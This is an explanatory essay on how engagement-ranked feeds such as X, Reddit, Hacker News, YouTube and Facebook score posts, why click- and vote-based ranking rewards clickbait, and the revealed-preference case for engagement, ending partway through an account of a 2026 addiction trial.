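# Recommender systems that optimise engagement and the ethics of clickbait: what gets amplified and whose preferences count

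## How a feed decides what to show

A recommender system is software that selects items from a larger pool and orders them for a user. Recommender systems pick the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, and the products near the top of an Amazon search. Social networks once mostly used a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders items mainly by how much engagement the platform predicts each will receive. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a workshop attended by academics and people from seven platforms.

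Engagement is any action a user takes on an item that the platform records, such as a click, an upvote, a reply, a share or time spent watching. Clickbait is a headline, thumbnail or post designed to win clicks by promising more, or revealing less, than an honest description would. If a feed ranks posts by expected clicks, a headline that gets more clicks moves up, whether or not readers are glad they clicked. People disagree about whether feeds should rank by something other than engagement, and if so, what. Some defend engagement as the best available evidence of what people want. Others would rank by what users endorse on reflection, count the effects on people other than the user, or let each user choose. All of these positions make assumptions about how feeds work.

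### From millions of posts to thirty-five

X is the easiest platform to describe because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes this, but also reports complaints that the January 2026 version showed outsiders very little. On 13 August X added its working weights and the code it uses to train and run its ranking model, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press.

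A feed selects items in stages. The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and no single model can score all of them each time somebody opens the app, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck explain in *Agentic AI* (2026). Instead, a search that needs little computation picks out candidates, and a model that needs much more ranks only those.

On X, one system keeps recent posts from followed accounts in memory. Another finds posts from other accounts by turning the user and every post into lists of numbers and taking the posts whose lists best match the user's. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, estimates that these systems and some smaller sources yield a few thousand candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 code gathered about 1,700. X then removes duplicates, posts past an age limit,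 posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

A transformer, the kind of neural network that also runs chatbots, then uses the user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how likely they are to take each of a set of actions on each candidate post. The description that X (2026) published with its May code lists fifteen actions. Eleven are welcome or neutral, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, sharing, lingering and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August version. X has also removed nearly all of its hand-written rules about relevance, so the model's predictions of what suits a user are based on what that user and others did before.

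A formula then combines each post's predictions into one score, which X adjusts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. X can also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives it a chance to collect some reactions. X selects fifty posts, runs a last check for spam, gore and similar content, and shows thirty-five.

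The system adds whatever the user does next to the history it uses for its next predictions. Users can click only on posts they are shown, so the system learns mainly about posts it selected and collects little data on interests the feed has never served.

### The value function

The formula in the middle is the value function: it combines the predicted actions, and sometimes other scores, into the number by which the feed ranks items. The core of it is usually a weighted sum,

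score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

where P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the platform sets. In this invented example a click has weight 1, a like 2 and a reply 10, and two posts compete for one place.

| | Weight | Honest post | Clickbait post |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(click) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| P(like) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| P(reply) | 10 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| **Score** | | **0.11** | **0.24** |
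| Predicted "worth your time" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Score with that term** | | **0.41** | **0.34** |

On engagement alone, the clickbait post scores more than twice as high as the honest post, although fewer people would like it. Small changes to the weights don't help much. With the reply weight set to zero, clickbait still leads, 0.14 to 0.09. The like weight would have to exceed 15 for the honest post to score higher.

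The last two rows draw on item-level surveys, which ask a user about one item, for instance whether it was worth their time. Few people see these questions, so platforms train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. With the predictions in the table, any weight above 0.325 on the predicted answer puts the honest post first. But the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 is generous. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform told the workshop its predictions correlated with real answers at only about 0.2. A weak predictor tends to give answers close to the average. If the model had predicted 0.45 and 0.35, the weight would have needed to exceed 1.3.

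A value function can also include a quality signal, which is a score for the item that does not depend on the viewer. One example is a classifier's estimate that a headline is clickbait.

X's real weights look like this, in Antipov's list from August 2026:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
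| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. Some readers of the code quickly divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term on average subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

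It is hard to tell from the weights alone what X values. Li and Gao, in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), call the weighting the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. That is partly right, but a large weight may only compensate for a rare action, as JOPR points out. A fair comparison would need the typical probability of each action as well as its weight.

More usefully, Li and Gao observe that in a weighted sum every predicted action trades against every other at a fixed rate. One unit of reply probability was worth 27 units of like probability under Twitter's 2023 weights and ten under the August 2026 weights. Whatever the rate, a post that few people would answer thoughtfully can make up the difference with enough quick reactions. In the invented example, clicks and replies compensated for missing likes.

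The weights also change. In 2023 Twitter's formula appeared to contain no prediction of passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this because people slow down to stare at trash they would never repost. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Taken at face value, 25 seconds count for as much as a 20% chance of a like. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each version with AI help, reports that X then raised the like weight from 0.5 to 0.708, and that a later release, from after 24 November, kept it there but changed "not interested" from −53.07 to −55.72. X has also written labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says a labelled post gets no credit for the action it tries to prompt, but Mick could not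 confirm that this rule is live, because the last switch is missing from the public code. All of these numbers are open to doubt because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders cannot verify that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

### Sites where one score serves everyone

Some sites rank without predicting anything about the viewer. They count votes, discount for age, and give everybody the same list. Reddit's "hot" order is the best-known case. In the code that Reddit kept public until 2017, a post's score is

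hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

where s is upvotes minus downvotes and t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. The logarithm means that the step from 1 net vote to 10 adds as much as the step from 10 to 100. The time term adds one point for every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. So a post with 100 net votes ties with a post that has 10 and went up 12.5 hours later. Nothing on the page actually decays. Newer posts simply start higher, and an old post needs ten times the votes for every half-day it has been around.

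Hacker News, a site for technology links, divides instead. In the version that its founder Paul Graham released, the score is

(p − 1)^0.8 / (h + 2)^1.8

with p the story's points and h its age in hours. Subtracting one removes the submitter's own vote, and the site multiplies the result by penalties for certain kinds of story. Because the age term has the larger exponent, time beats votes. To hold its score while h + 2 doubles, a story needs nearly five times as many points. A one-hour-old story with 6 points outranks a ten-hour-old story with 101.

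Both formulas use votes people have already cast, whereas X's value function uses predictions about one person. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but it gives a chemist and a football fan the same ranking, so such sites rely on splitting readers into communities or on an audience with similar tastes. Ranking by votes is still ranking by engagement, since an upvote is a recorded action like any other, so Reddit's move to predicted engagement in 2021 was a smaller change than it might sound.

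### What it means to "maximise" something

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean by the common claim that a platform maximises engagement, clicks or time spent. The first is that the company aims to raise an aggregate such as revenue or daily active users, a common measure of retention (whether users keep coming back). The second is that a team has its own goal, typically over six to twelve months, and measures it against a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the older ranking. The third is that engineers look at clicks, views or quality in a launch test, an experiment of a week or two that they run before releasing a change. The fourth is that the value function gives a weight to the probability that one user clicks on one item.

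A claim can be true at one of these levels and false at another. A company may care only about whether people return next month and still put a negative weight on clickbait, because it believes clickbait drives people away. Engineers also can't simply calculate the weights from the company's goal. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an unsolved statistical problem. Experiments that measure long-term retention have to be large and slow, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data mix up the effect of the ranking with differences between users, so in practice somebody makes an educated guess.

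YouTube changed how it weighted clicks around 2012, but the company goal behind the ranking may not have changed. It stopped ranking mainly by clicks and began to use watch time as well. YouTube reported that clicks fell in the short run and retention rose in the long run. Gamba and colleagues set out two explanations for the switch. One is quality, because misleading thumbnails won clicks for videos that didn't deliver, and people who feel cheated stop watching. The other is money, because longer sessions hold more advertisements. The reported results fit either explanation, since a viewer who comes back more often is probably less annoyed and certainly sees more ads.

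### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives an item compared with a stated baseline, often a chronological feed. The baseline is needed because any order, even a random one, puts some posts above others. The claim that "the algorithm amplifies outrage" is therefore incomplete without another feed for comparison.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X in 2024 and compared each account's For You feed with its Following feed, which was then chronological. For You contained 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarizing content. If 10 of every 100 posts in the Following feed were toxic, about 14 of every 100 in For You would be.

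The comparison is sensible, but newest-first is not a neutral order. People who post most often get the most space, and earlier recommendations helped build the list of followed accounts it draws on. The Following feed also leaves out accounts the user doesn't follow, so some of the 39.2% may come from the wider pool of posts rather than the order.

Platforms' internal tests also rarely compare a purely chronological feed with one ranked only by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the groups companies describe as chronological usually keep some quality filters and diversity rules, while the normal feed's ranking includes many terms besides predicted engagement. At Twitter, users in a long-running chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts than users of the ranked feed, which points the opposite way from the 2024 audit. But that figure compares a nearly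 chronological feed with engagement ranking plus whatever Twitter had added to suppress abuse, so it doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X had begun to rank its Following feed by algorithm too. Anyone repeating the 2024 comparison, which used that feed as its baseline, would first have to check that it still shows the newest posts first.

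## Why ranking by votes and clicks produces clickbait

Ranking by clicks or votes favours clickbait even if nobody designs the feed to do so, for three reasons: people click before they see the content, they vote most readily on things they can judge quickly, and writers learn what does well and make more of it.

### A click measures the promise

A reader decides whether to click after seeing a headline, a picture and perhaps the name of the source, but before reading the article. A click therefore shows how good the article looked, and it counts the same whether the reader finishes the article or closes it after five seconds.

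The best evidence on how much wording alone affects clicks comes from Upworthy, an American site famous for clickbait that reached about 50 million people a month in 2014. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked a few, showed them to random groups of visitors and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, selected from 22,743 with a filter they had registered in advance. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

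Those percentages are relative. One more negative word raises the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, which is three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. The effect is small, but differences between articles can't explain it, because all the headlines in a test led to the same story.

Negative words are only part of what makes people click. For a story about a little girl and some cartoons, the headline "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (typo in the original) got a click rate of 1.10%, while one that called her answers "Incredibly Troubling" got 0.66%. Each contains one negative word, so something else made the difference. My best guess is that the first headline did better because it doesn't reveal what she was choosing between.

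Some headlines make readers aware that they are missing something without telling them what it is. Journalists call this the curiosity gap. One of Upworthy's first successes, a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", drew 17 million views after the founders renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

Experiments have disagreed on whether such headlines work. Of the nine listed in *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025), two found a positive effect, three a negative one and four no clear effect. The paper's analysis of 8,977 Upworthy tests offers an explanation. It scored each headline for concreteness by averaging ratings of its words, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. More concrete headlines won more clicks in tests where the headlines were vague overall, but fewer in tests where they were already concrete. *Knowledge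 Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people deciding whether to read a chapter. Those who learned that they already knew a third of the material were more likely to read on than those who learned nothing about how much they knew.

Ranking by clicks therefore pushes headlines towards withholding whatever amount of information gets the most people to click, which is less than all of it. That amount has no particular connection with what a reader needs to know to decide whether the article is worth reading.

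Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reports that about 22% of the tests probably didn't assign headlines at random. His best guess is that for some months a cache showed everyone the same headline until the cache expired, then showed everyone the next one. Robertson's team repeated the analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. The tests ran in a sidebar on Upworthy's own article pages, so the participants had already come to Upworthy, and no re-analysis can remove that limit. Click rates also fell over the life of the site, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign that the style worked best while it was new.

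### Quick votes and early votes

Votes can reflect what people thought of an article after reading it, which makes them seem a better signal than clicks, but people can also vote without reading. Paul Graham described the consequence in *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (2009), two years after he opened the site. He called it the fluff principle: on a site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless somebody takes specific measures to stop them. A reader has to do some work to decide whether to upvote a proof of a new theorem. An amusing cartoon takes less work, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people upvote it without reading it.

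Suppose 100 people open a cartoon and 100 open a long essay, and half of those who finish either one vote for it. If everyone finishes the cartoon but only one in five finishes the essay, the cartoon gets 50 votes and the essay gets 10. Readers who finished them liked the two equally, yet under the Hacker News formula the cartoon scores about 3.6 times as high. The gap would be wider if the essay's readers took an hour to finish, because the formula lowers a post's score as it ages.

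Graham's evidence was his experience of running one site and using another, and some of it counts against his argument. He had expected to need weighted votes to keep rubbish off Hacker News's front page, and by 2009 he hadn't needed them. But the site banned kitten pictures and political diatribes, and its editors rewrote what he called "linkbait" titles, so its front page doesn't show what voting would do without moderation.

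A vote also influences later votes. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral tested this in an experiment published in 2013. For five months they worked with a news site similar to Reddit, randomly raising or lowering the starting scores of 101,281 comments while leaving others alone. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untreated comment. The boosted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

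Unlike artificial upvotes, artificial downvotes had roughly no net effect in the long run, because they attracted both some further downvotes and upvotes from people correcting them. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the upward bias was specific to this site or common to online voting, which data from one site can't establish.

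Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little sign that the extra votes came from a high score drawing in people who like to upvote. The manipulation increased voting overall, but it also raised the share of upvotes within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was people changing their judgment. Popularity seems to draw clicks too. In an experiment in *Curiosity Is Contagious*, people were more curious about questions they believed were popular, and more likely to reveal the answers.

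Where votes decide position, early votes also count for more than later ones. Under Reddit's old "hot" formula, going from one net vote to two was worth as much as being 3.8 hours newer, while going from 100 to 101 was worth about three minutes. This favoured posts that people can judge at a glance, because they are the most likely to collect some votes early.

Luck and herding can raise a bad post's ranking only so far. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* quotes findings from experiments in which separate groups of listeners ranked the same songs. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Most posts on most sites are presumably in that middle group.

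### Creators competing for engagement

People also write posts to suit the ranking, though the discussion so far has treated the posts as fixed. Graham noticed writers producing pieces to draw traffic from particular sites. He also saw people who posted on both Reddit and Hacker News write two versions, "a flame" for Reddit and something calmer for Hacker News.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this as a game. Several creators each make one post, and each chooses how much quality to put in, q, and how many tricks, g. A trick is anything that raises engagement while making the post worse for the user, such as a sensational title. In one of their examples,

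engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = q − g/t + α

where γ is at least 0 and below 1, so a trick is a cheaper way to raise engagement than quality is. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the value of a post into which nobody put any effort. The platform shows the post with the most engagement among those worth at least zero to the user, because below zero the user leaves. The creator of that post earns 1. All creators pay their costs, whether or not the platform shows their work.

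Suppose tricks take no effort (γ = 0), all users are alike, t = 2 and α = 1. Four possible posts then compare as follows.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Creator's cost | Engagement | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality and tricks | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The user would like the post with quality and no tricks best, but it ranks below both posts with tricks. Suppose a creator with quality 0.5 stops at 2.9 tricks. A rival with the same quality can go to 2.95 and take the creator's place in the ranking with no extra effort. Both keep adding tricks until they reach 3, stopping only because the user would leave at 3.01. At 3, the user gets exactly as much from the feed as from closing it.

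Creators still gain from quality in this game. Half a unit of quality lets a creator add one more unit of tricks, so engagement rises by 1.5. With two creators, the winning post has an average quality of two-thirds, as high as it would be if the platform could rank by quality alone. But under engagement ranking, creators add enough tricks to cancel the benefit, and the user gets 0. Under ranking by quality, the user would get 1⅔ on average. If the platform picked posts at random, the user would get 1, because creators would gain nothing from quality or tricks and would invest in neither.

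Immorlica and colleagues prove a more general version of the comparison with random recommendation. If all users are alike and get some value from a post made with no effort, they do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendation at any γ below 1. If they get no value from such a post, they get zero under both systems.

They also prove that when tricks take effort and users are alike, posts with more tricks have at least as much quality as posts with fewer, because a creator who adds tricks has to add enough quality to keep the user from leaving. This would explain why careful reporting so often appears under a silly headline, and it means that clickbait isn't a reliable sign of a bad article.

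Their test of this on real posts is weak. They used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users, measuring a tweet's tricks by the anger readers perceived in it and its quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive, as predicted, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes directly, regardless of quality.

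Immorlica and colleagues also find that making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what users see, because creators still need the tricks and have less effort left for anything else. They conclude that publishing the ranking formula might help, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. When users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because creators target separate groups of users, each too small to justify much investment.

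How much of this applies to real feeds depends on the assumptions. The result about random recommendation assumes that users are alike. With two kinds of user, it may or may not hold, because a post that the less tolerant users barely accept still benefits the more tolerant ones. The random baseline is also more favourable than a real one would be, because it draws only on posts that users would accept. A random draw from everything uploaded to a large platform would be mostly spam and strangers' personal photos.

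The assumption that fits clickbait worst is that users can see the tricks before they decide whether to engage with a post. This is reasonable for an angry tweet, which is fully visible on the screen, but not for a misleading headline. In their YouTube example, Immorlica and colleagues address this by assuming that a disappointed user quits the platform rather than skips the video. But people take a while to quit, and in the meantime creators can push the value of a post below zero, so the model may be too optimistic on this point.

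### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

YouTube had a clear example of this problem in early 2012. The site placed video responses prominently beside the original video, and its suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. Some women, soon known as reply girls, uploaded short and often pointless responses to popular videos, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. They also copied the popular videos' tags, according to an interviewer for WNYC Studios. Many viewers clicked "dislike", which the system reportedly counted as engagement.

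Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering director, said in that interview that reply girls were not the only reason YouTube shifted from clicks towards watch time. He also described thumbnails that showed a boxer being knocked out, on videos of somebody merely talking about the fight. Views fell by 20% immediately after the switch, according to YouTube's later account, while time spent watching rose.

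Before YouTube had finished explaining its ranking goal, some creators had begun making shorter videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had begun making longer ones to collect more minutes. In its 2012 announcement, YouTube told both groups that they had misread the goal, which was to lengthen the whole viewing session, and advised them to "stay away from questionable optimization strategies". That advice could work only if such strategies didn't help creators, but Fortune (2019) reported complaints from critics inside and outside the company that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

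Watch time does catch deceptive clickbait. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (2026) distinguishes deceptive clickbait, where the headline has little to do with the story, from non-deceptive clickbait, which creates suspense without misrepresenting the story. A viewer who clicks to see a knockout and finds a man in his bedroom leaves within seconds, and the ranking can learn from that. But if the video shows the knockout after nine minutes of padding, the time viewers spend watching the padding counts in the video's favour.

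YouTube eventually reached a similar view. In 2021 it acknowledged that not all watch time is equal and described surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards what it calls "valued watchtime".

### Facebook pays for comments

Facebook made the opposite move in January 2018 because it had concluded that people were spending too much time passively watching videos, and it wanted them to interact. The company presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. According to internal documents that later became public, it also acted because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

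The new metric, "meaningful social interactions", gave points for each action. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reports the values from an internal note: 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least about five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A hostile comment such as "You should be ashamed of yourself" would have earned as many points as 30 likes from the same person.

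Facebook based these numbers on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and on experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, which it used to predict how much more people would then post. It did this in little more than a month. As one outside researcher pointed out to Metz, the documents don't mention asking people about the content of the posts and comments. A formula that counts comments regardless of their content gives a quarrel the same credit as a friendly conversation.

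Facebook told publishers in advance that comments, shares and messages would count for more than likes and reactions, in a message that appears in Digiday's *‘This change will take some time to figure out’*. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes his main example, a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and its pieces on self-care and animals did poorly.

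Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly but used what worked.

Most of this comes from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively is likely to welcome someone else to blame. Nieman Lab reported data from about fourteen months after the change showing that divisive topics had risen and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages, but it added that such content might have risen even without the ranking change. But Facebook's own research is consistent with the complaints. A memo from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that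 the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. When Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

The change mostly met the company's goals at first, slowing the fall in comments and raising the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, but according to a 2019 note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the News Feed rose. By early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that the metric no longer helped to increase sessions. The company later revised the weights several times. It cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in 2020 decided to reduce it to zero.

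### When tricks cost almost nothing

Some publishers have no reputation to protect and don't need readers to return. The Integrity Institute's *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3*, examined a site that showed a plain page to general visitors and a page full of advertisements to those who arrived from Facebook. At a typical rate of $5 per thousand advertisements, a visitor who clicked through the picture gallery and saw 40 advertisements would earn the site about 20 cents. A business like this earns the same from a visit however annoyed the visitor is by the end.

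Such publishers were producing clickbait on an industrial scale long before language models could write it. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already done well elsewhere, which saved them the work of writing and let them know in advance what would get engagement.

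Generative AI lowers the production costs that copying didn't. It can produce Upworthy's 25 headlines in seconds, along with a new picture and a reworded article that a duplicate filter won't match. In the Immorlica model, this brings γ close to zero for everybody, which on its own would not reduce quality. But the model has a fixed number of creators who make one post each. It doesn't include a single operator who makes ten thousand posts and needs only a few to succeed, and I expect that change to matter more. If each post costs a tenth of a cent to make, one 20-cent visitor pays for 200 of them.

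### What it costs to demote clickbait

A platform can also leave its engagement predictions alone and subtract a penalty for clickbait, but it first has to define clickbait. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) describes a two-part test of whether a headline withholds information readers need to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerates the article. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds information. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, since the article's point is that eating too many apples is bad for you. Facebook sorted tens of thousands of headlines this way and built a system to recognise phrases common in clickbait.

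Demotion reduces a platform's engagement at first. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was above that of a holdout group. In its 2021 account, YouTube says only that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The two accounts may describe different points in the same test, and in both, watch time was higher by the end.

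Facebook tested the reverse by removing many of the quality terms from some users' ranking. The terms against clickbait and against "ad farms", sites that exist to show advertisements, made the most difference. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everybody else. A software fault produced a similar short-term result. Search Engine Land reports that the fault repeatedly stopped Facebook from demoting posts properly over about five months, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, linked it to small, temporary increases in its internal metrics.

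These figures come second-hand, from books and leaked documents, and the Facebook group lost several quality terms at once, so nobody can attribute the two-year decline to clickbait alone. But the direction is the same at both companies, and the early loss from demotion was half a percent or less. The experiments also don't measure how creators would respond. Viewers with and without the demotion choose from the same pool of posts, so if publishers make less clickbait because it no longer ranks well, both groups benefit and the comparison doesn't capture that benefit.

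The timing matters because a platform deciding from a short launch test would have seen YouTube's demotion as a mistake. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to keep holdout groups for at least 12 months and publish the aggregate results. Facebook's reversal came sometime between one month and two years, so even 12 months might not have been enough to see it. Staff would also need a reason to wait, and the Institute notes elsewhere that companies in many cases tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement.

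## The case for engagement as what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking know about clickbait, but they argue that every alternative requires someone to decide what users ought to see, and that what users do is better evidence of what they want than anything else a platform can collect. Economists made much the same argument about shoppers long before online feeds existed.

### Choices instead of answers

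A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the idea in a 1938 article on consumer behaviour. Economists had explained demand by utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good, but nobody could measure utility. Samuelson wanted a theory based only on prices and purchases.

It rests on a condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p, although basket y would have cost no more:

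p·x ≥ p·y

If she later buys y at some other prices q, that must be because x now costs more than she is spending:

q·x > q·y

On a feed, people mostly spend time rather than money. If a viewer with a free hour watches three 20-minute crime episodes when she could have watched a 50-minute documentary, she has revealed a preference for the episodes. If she picks the documentary the next evening, when she again has an hour free and equally good episodes are available, either her choices are inconsistent or her tastes have changed.

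The same viewer may sincerely say in a survey that she would like more documentaries. But she gives up nothing by saying so, whereas watching crime shows takes up her evening. People also tend to give answers that make them look good. For both reasons, many economists came to trust people's choices more than their stated preferences.

The axiom only requires choices to be consistent, though. Someone who buys cigarettes every day and always regrets it can satisfy it. To conclude that people are better off with what they choose, an economist must also assume that they are usually the best judges of their own interests. Defenders of engagement ranking rely on that assumption at least as much as on Samuelson.

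### What engineers like about behaviour

Engineers had more practical reasons for relying on behaviour. Gamba and colleagues trace them to a 2008 paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky: behaviour produces far more data than ratings do, it doesn't depend on what each person means by three stars, and it records what people do rather than what they say. Most people rarely rate anything, so a feed built on ratings would have little data about most of its users.

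Cristos Goodrow, who wrote YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendations, says the system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. He contrasts this with 2008, when YouTube ranked videos by overall popularity on one "Trending" page. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos was shown the latest sports and music, and few people watched the videos on that page. Behavioural data lets the system treat the same action differently for different users. If a user shares every video, including ones they rate at one or two stars, the system learns to give that user's shares little weight.

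Defenders also argue that behaviour is hard to fake at scale. Anyone can cast a dishonest vote in a second, but imitating the viewing habits of thousands of real people takes work, and a personalised feed depends heavily on the user's own history, which strangers can't edit. The argument is reasonable for casual cheating but less convincing for organised campaigns, and Cunningham and colleagues say that people can game engagement. They add that a small fraction of users commonly produces most of it. So although the data is plentiful, much of it comes from heavy users, who may want different things from everyone else.

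### People come back

Defenders of engagement ranking argue that returning to an app is better evidence of what people want than a click, because people who return already know what the app is like. Those who regret the time they spent can delete it or try a rival. If engagement ranking gave people what they didn't want, defenders argue, a feed without it should keep users at least as well.

Long-running experiments suggest the opposite. Several platforms told the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on chronological feeds. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep returning, and the difference lasted for months or years. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological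 feed in 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich which found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

The length of these tests matters because people who are used to a product often use it less just after it changes. That reaction should have worn off in a holdout that has run for several years.

But a count of posts seen measures use, which might fall for several reasons. A chronological feed ends when users reach the posts they saw that morning, while a ranked feed can go on to older posts or posts by strangers. Some of the 38% may be people who had caught up. Engagement predictions also can't explain the whole difference, since the normal feed ranks by other things too. And like the tests of demoting clickbait, these experiments couldn't show what people would post if the whole site were chronological.

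### Time and value under oath

In 2026, lawyers in several American trials questioned executives about whether use is evidence of value. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old plaintiff, Kaley, alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He described a "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also do things more when they are addicted. Zuckerberg said that could be true, but he didn't think it applied to Instagram.

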